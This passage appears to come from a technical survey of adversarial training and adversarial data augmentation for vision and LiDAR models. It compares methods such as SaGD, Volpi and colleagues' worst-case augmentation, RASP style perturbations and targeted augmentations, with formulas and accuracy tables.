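Most of the gain came from adversarial training. Without it, the average AUROC fell to 80.4%. Removing the sharpness-aware updates lowered the average only to 94.5%, but the miss rate rose to 32.4%. The choice of training attack also mattered a lot. SaGD uses Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds noise to the attack's loss. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD, the average AUROC was 71.7%, and even on clean images it was only 60.3%. Doubling the test attack's budget to 16/255 doubled the standard SaGD model's miss rate and lowered its AUROC by 6.7 points.

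These figures probably overstate SaGD's protection. The five attacks come from a general toolbox for fooling classifiers, and Li and colleagues do not describe an attack on the nearest-neighbour distance that SaGD uses to reject images. Undefended detectors also did suspiciously well in the same tests. ODIN kept an AUROC of 55.2% under PGD at 8/255, whereas Chen and colleagues reduced it to 1.1% at half that budget by attacking the confidence that ODIN relies on. The two studies used different networks but mostly the same test datasets, and such a large gap suggests that attacking SaGD's distance score directly would do considerably more damage.

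## Perturbing training images to prepare for unseen domains

When unfamiliar images show known classes in a new form, a classifier should recognise them rather than reject them. A network trained on MNIST's white-on-black digits should recognise a 7 on a photographed house number, but usually it does not. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits, and it correctly classified only 28.3% of the house numbers in SVHN. Accuracy drops because of domain shift, a difference between the training distribution and the distribution on which the network is used.

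Domain adaptation prepares a network for a new domain by using unlabelled images from that domain during training. For example, someone with unlabelled photographs of house numbers can train the network to produce similar features for those photographs and the labelled training images, much as TTP's generators matched real images of a target class. Domain generalisation has no target images, so it cannot aim perturbations at a known distribution. It can only push the training images in directions that raise the network's loss, and the unseen domain may lie elsewhere.

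### The worst case among nearby distributions

Volpi and colleagues train for the worst distribution within some distance of the source:

minimise over θ the maximum over P of E_P[L(θ; x, y)], subject to D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, P₀ is the source distribution, E_P is the average over a distribution P, and ρ limits how far P can be from P₀. D is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average penalty for turning one distribution into the other by moving its examples. The penalty for moving an image from x₀ to x is ½‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖², where φ gives the activations at the last hidden layer. The penalty for changing a label is infinite, so every image keeps its label.

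Measuring distance in feature space allows large pixel changes that preserve the content, such as adding colour to a grey image. Turning a black 32-by-32 image mid-grey is an L2 change of 27.7, more than 50 times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. However, the network itself defines the feature distance. Given the results of Sabour and colleagues, a small feature distance does not guarantee that the old label is still right.

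Searching over all distributions is intractable, so the method replaces the limit ρ with a penalty. The problem then splits into one search per image:

maximise L(θ; x, y) − (γ/2)‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖² over x

The penalty weight γ controls how far perturbed images move from the originals in feature space. If the loss rises by 2 for every unit of movement, the best distance is 2/γ, which is 2 units for γ = 1 and 0.2 for γ = 10. A smaller γ therefore prepares the network for more distant domains.

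For large γ, training on these images is roughly the same as adding a term to the ordinary loss:

(1/2γ) · ‖w_y − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ‖²

where wⱼ is the final layer's weight vector for class j, pⱼ is that class's probability and y is the correct class. (The paper's theorem leaves out the factor of ½ that its proof produces.) The term vanishes when the network is certain of the correct answer. With two classes, it is 16 times as large at 60% confidence in the correct class as at 90%. Ordinary weight penalties instead pull all weights toward zero, whatever the image.

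### The training loop

For digits, the procedure is:

1. Train the network for 100 updates on the current dataset.
2. Hold the weights fixed, draw as many images as the original dataset contained, and take 15 gradient steps on the pixels of each to raise the penalised loss.
3. Add the results to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there have been K rounds, then train on the enlarged dataset.

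Unlike standard adversarial training, this loop keeps its perturbed images from one update to the next and sets no pixel budget. Later rounds can also perturb images that earlier rounds changed, so the dataset spreads further from the source as K grows.

### Results on digits and street scenes

The table shows accuracy after training on MNIST alone, with γ = 1:

| Test set | Ordinary training | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
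|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| USPS (scanned postal digits) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 76.8% |

The method improved accuracy on the three distant domains, but the network still misclassified two thirds of the house numbers. Accuracy fell on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues explain that a worst-case search does not explore domains so close to the source.

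Without target images, nobody can tune γ for the target. Volpi and colleagues therefore trained seven networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the prediction of the most confident network. This raised accuracy further, though not on USPS. For single networks, γ had surprisingly little effect. With K = 4, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as γ went from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, with no clear trend. The fixed number of gradient steps may limit the distance more than the penalty does.

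They also compared the method, which uses no target images, with ADDA, an adaptation method that uses unlabelled ones. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but it was worse on SYN and failed to converge on SVHN.

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes in which the network must label every pixel. The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each class, the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. Each network trained on 900 images of one place in one condition. These are the averages over two other places in five conditions each, with K = 1:

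| Training images | Ordinary training | With perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3% | 22.4% |
| Highway, fog | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Highway, night | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| Highway, spring | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Highway, winter | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| City, dawn | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| City, fog | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| City, night | 18.7% | 22.2% |
| City, spring | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Perturbed training images improved the highway networks in all 50 test conditions. The network trained on night images improved the most, probably because ordinary training on them fits the network too closely to dark scenes. But perturbed images made the network trained on the city in spring worse in nine of ten conditions, and a developer without target images could not have known.

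### Why raw adversarial noise makes poor training data

An adversarial perturbation only has to raise the loss, and the easiest way to do that is often a pattern no camera or artist would produce. Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020) note in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* that training on such examples tends to leave accuracy on ordinary test images about the same or lower. They conjecture that the network wastes capacity learning to handle changes that may never occur in natural data.

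They address this by turning the gradient into a natural transformation. One version warps the image by moving each pixel slightly, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently. The other recolours the image and penalises changes to its edges, most heavily in areas that had none. When they repeatedly warped a picture of a rugby ball away from its correct label, the ball flattened until the classifier labelled it a ski. Warping it toward the most likely wrong label instead made it rounder, and it ended up as a baseball.

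The gains were tiny. The best structured version beat the best standard augmentation by 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points when training from scratch on three datasets. When fine-tuning, the structured version beat the best alternative, which was no augmentation, by 0.06 to 0.19 points. The tests used images from the training distribution, so they provide little evidence about performance on unseen domains.

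### Perturbing only the style

Kim and Han (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, restrict the perturbation to style. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel mostly reflect style, such as colour and texture, while the arrangement of values within the grid reflects content. Their method, RASP, replaces the channel z with

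σ′ · (z − μ)/σ + μ′

and adjusts only μ′ and σ′. A layer with 64 channels has just 128 such numbers, so the perturbation cannot draw a pattern at a particular place in the image. RASP takes up to five gradient steps toward a random wrong class, stops once the correct class's probability falls below 0.8, and trains the network on the result with the correct label. A further step blends in the content of the unperturbed features.

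Comparing RASP with and without its stopping rule tests whether restricting the perturbation helps. On Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, Kim and Han trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 63.9% with ordinary training, 65.7% with RASP but no stopping rule, and 67.3% with the rule, so the restriction accounted for nearly half the gain. It helped on art, product pictures and photographs but slightly hurt on clip art, the hardest of the four, where more extreme styles were useful. The digit experiment showed the same trade-off between near and distant domains.

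Accuracy also depends on where the perturbation is applied. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, ordinary training reached 78.3% accuracy. Perturbing the style of the three colour channels raised this to 81.4%, perturbing one early block of features to 83.0%, and perturbing three blocks to 84.7%. Colour statistics capture tint and contrast, while features can also capture brushwork or line drawing.

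The perturbation may not need a target class. Pushing the style away from the correct class gave 84.1% on PACS, only 0.6 points lower than pushing it toward a random wrong class. Luo and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two directions for their transformations.

### Plausible deformations in three dimensions

*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini et al., 2023) applies the idea to LiDAR scans, which record a street as a cloud of points. The method learns a grid of small shifts that makes a trained network mislabel cars. Each point can move only along its line of sight to the sensor, by at most 30 cm, and nearby points must move similarly. With these limits, the deformed car is still one the sensor could have recorded.

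Lehner and colleagues trained on scans from Germany and tested on Waymo, a dataset recorded in the United States with a different sensor. The mIoU was 29.4% with ordinary training and 37.7% with the plausible deformations. Training with two attacks that had no plausibility constraints lowered it to 24.9% and 27.2%, although these attacks were far better at fooling the original network. The comparison does not isolate the effect of plausibility, because the unconstrained attacks also computed a separate deformation for each car, while Lehner and colleagues reused the same shifts on many cars.

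Leaving out the reflection values was much simpler and worked almost as well. LiDAR records how strongly each point reflects light, but the scale differs between sensors. Without these values, the ordinary network's mIoU rose from 29.4% to 37.4% on Waymo but fell by five points on German scans. Adding the deformations then raised the Waymo score to 40.4%. An engineer who knew that the scales differ could have removed the reflection values without any adversarial search.

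### Augmentation from knowledge of the domain

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) use that kind of knowledge to design "targeted" augmentations. These randomise features that vary between domains but don't help prediction, and preserve features that vary between domains and do help. "Targeted" here doesn't refer to a target class.

Hospitals stain tissue slides in slightly different colours, and a network can learn to associate a hospital's colour with tumours. Randomly shifting the stain colour of training images removes this cue without distorting the cells. A network trained this way reached 90.5% accuracy on slides from an unseen hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative.

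Each fixed wildlife camera has its own background. Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species, which changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. Macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications for each species and then averages over species, was 30.2% on unseen cameras with ordinary training, 33.3% with the best alternative and 36.5% with copy-paste. Pasting onto backgrounds from any camera gave only 34.7%, because habitat helps identify the species, as an elephant is unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest.

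A linear model shows why more images from the same few places do not solve the problem. With D training domains and p domain-dependent features, where D is smaller than p, the avoidable error on new domains is at least

C · (1 − D/p)

even with unlimited images per domain. C is the avoidable error of a model that ignores every domain-dependent feature. With 50 cameras and 505 such features, the bound is 90% of C. If only five of the features are useful and augmentation randomises the other 500, the model has just five left to learn, and 50 cameras can be enough.

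These gains are much larger than those of Luo and colleagues, but the tasks differ and Gao and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations. Their approach also requires someone to know which differences matter, and copy-paste requires outlines of the animals. The gains were smaller when they fine-tuned CLIP, a stronger starting network. Stain changes then raised accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, and copy-paste raised macro F1 from 43.5% to 45.5%. On the slides, large-scale pretraining raised accuracy more than the augmentation did.

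### Does adversarial augmentation still add anything?

Recent comparisons suggest that it does, but mainly in its restricted forms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on one style at a time and tested it on the other three. These are the average accuracies:

| Training method | PACS | Office-Home |
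|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Volpi and colleagues | 61.1% | 44.8% |
| RandConv (random filters) | 62.7% | 44.1% |
| MixStyle (mixed style statistics) | – | 50.7% |
| AdvST | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| LEAwareSGD | 69.5% | 54.4% |

RandConv and MixStyle do not use adversarial search, yet each beat the 2018 method on one dataset, MixStyle by almost six points. AdvST, which searches for the hardest settings of ordinary image transformations instead of changing pixels freely, beat both. Zhang and colleagues' LEAwareSGD also trains on adversarial transformations, but it lowers the learning rate when training becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Its lead over AdvST therefore probably comes more from the optimiser than from the perturbations.

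Style transfer can also add variety by copying the look of real pictures from outside the training domain. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes several methods that take styles from ImageNet because no target images are available. This could supply styles that other augmentation misses, since *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that augmentation methods, including adversarial ones, cannot cover arbitrary styles far from the source. The choice of styles also matters, and *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that earlier work often used very few, in one case only eight. It remains unclear whether an adversarial search still helps when the collection of styles is already large and varied.

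There is more direct evidence for the case where unlabelled target images are available. Koskinioti, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Size does not Fit All*, adapted networks that outline organs in medical scans. Their adversarial step mixes the styles of source and target scans, then adjusts the mixture and some added noise to make the source scans as hard as possible to segment. The table gives Dice scores, which are 1 when the predicted and true outlines match perfectly and 0 when they do not overlap:

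| Task | No adaptation | Adaptation | Adaptation with adversarial styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, six new sites | 0.389 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Heart, MRI to CT | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Heart, CT to MRI | 0.106 | 0.761 | 0.787 |

Adaptation provided most of the improvement. The adversarial step added 0.02 to 0.03, with a larger gain at the hardest prostate site (from 0.745 to 0.781) than at the easiest (from 0.917 to 0.923). But the version without this step also lacks style mixing, so some of the gain may come from training on blends of source and target styles.

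Lehner and colleagues ran a cleaner test with car detection. Their adaptation method rescaled the German cars to the average size of cars in the target data. On Waymo, average precision was 40.9% with ordinary training, 44.6% with adversarial deformations, 49.3% with rescaling and 51.3% with both. Rescaling used only one fact about the target and helped more than the deformations, but combining them still added two points. Average size gives no information about dents, and the deformations added far more on simulated cars that were both damaged and of unusual types, where average precision rose from 48.2% with rescaling alone to 76.4% with both.
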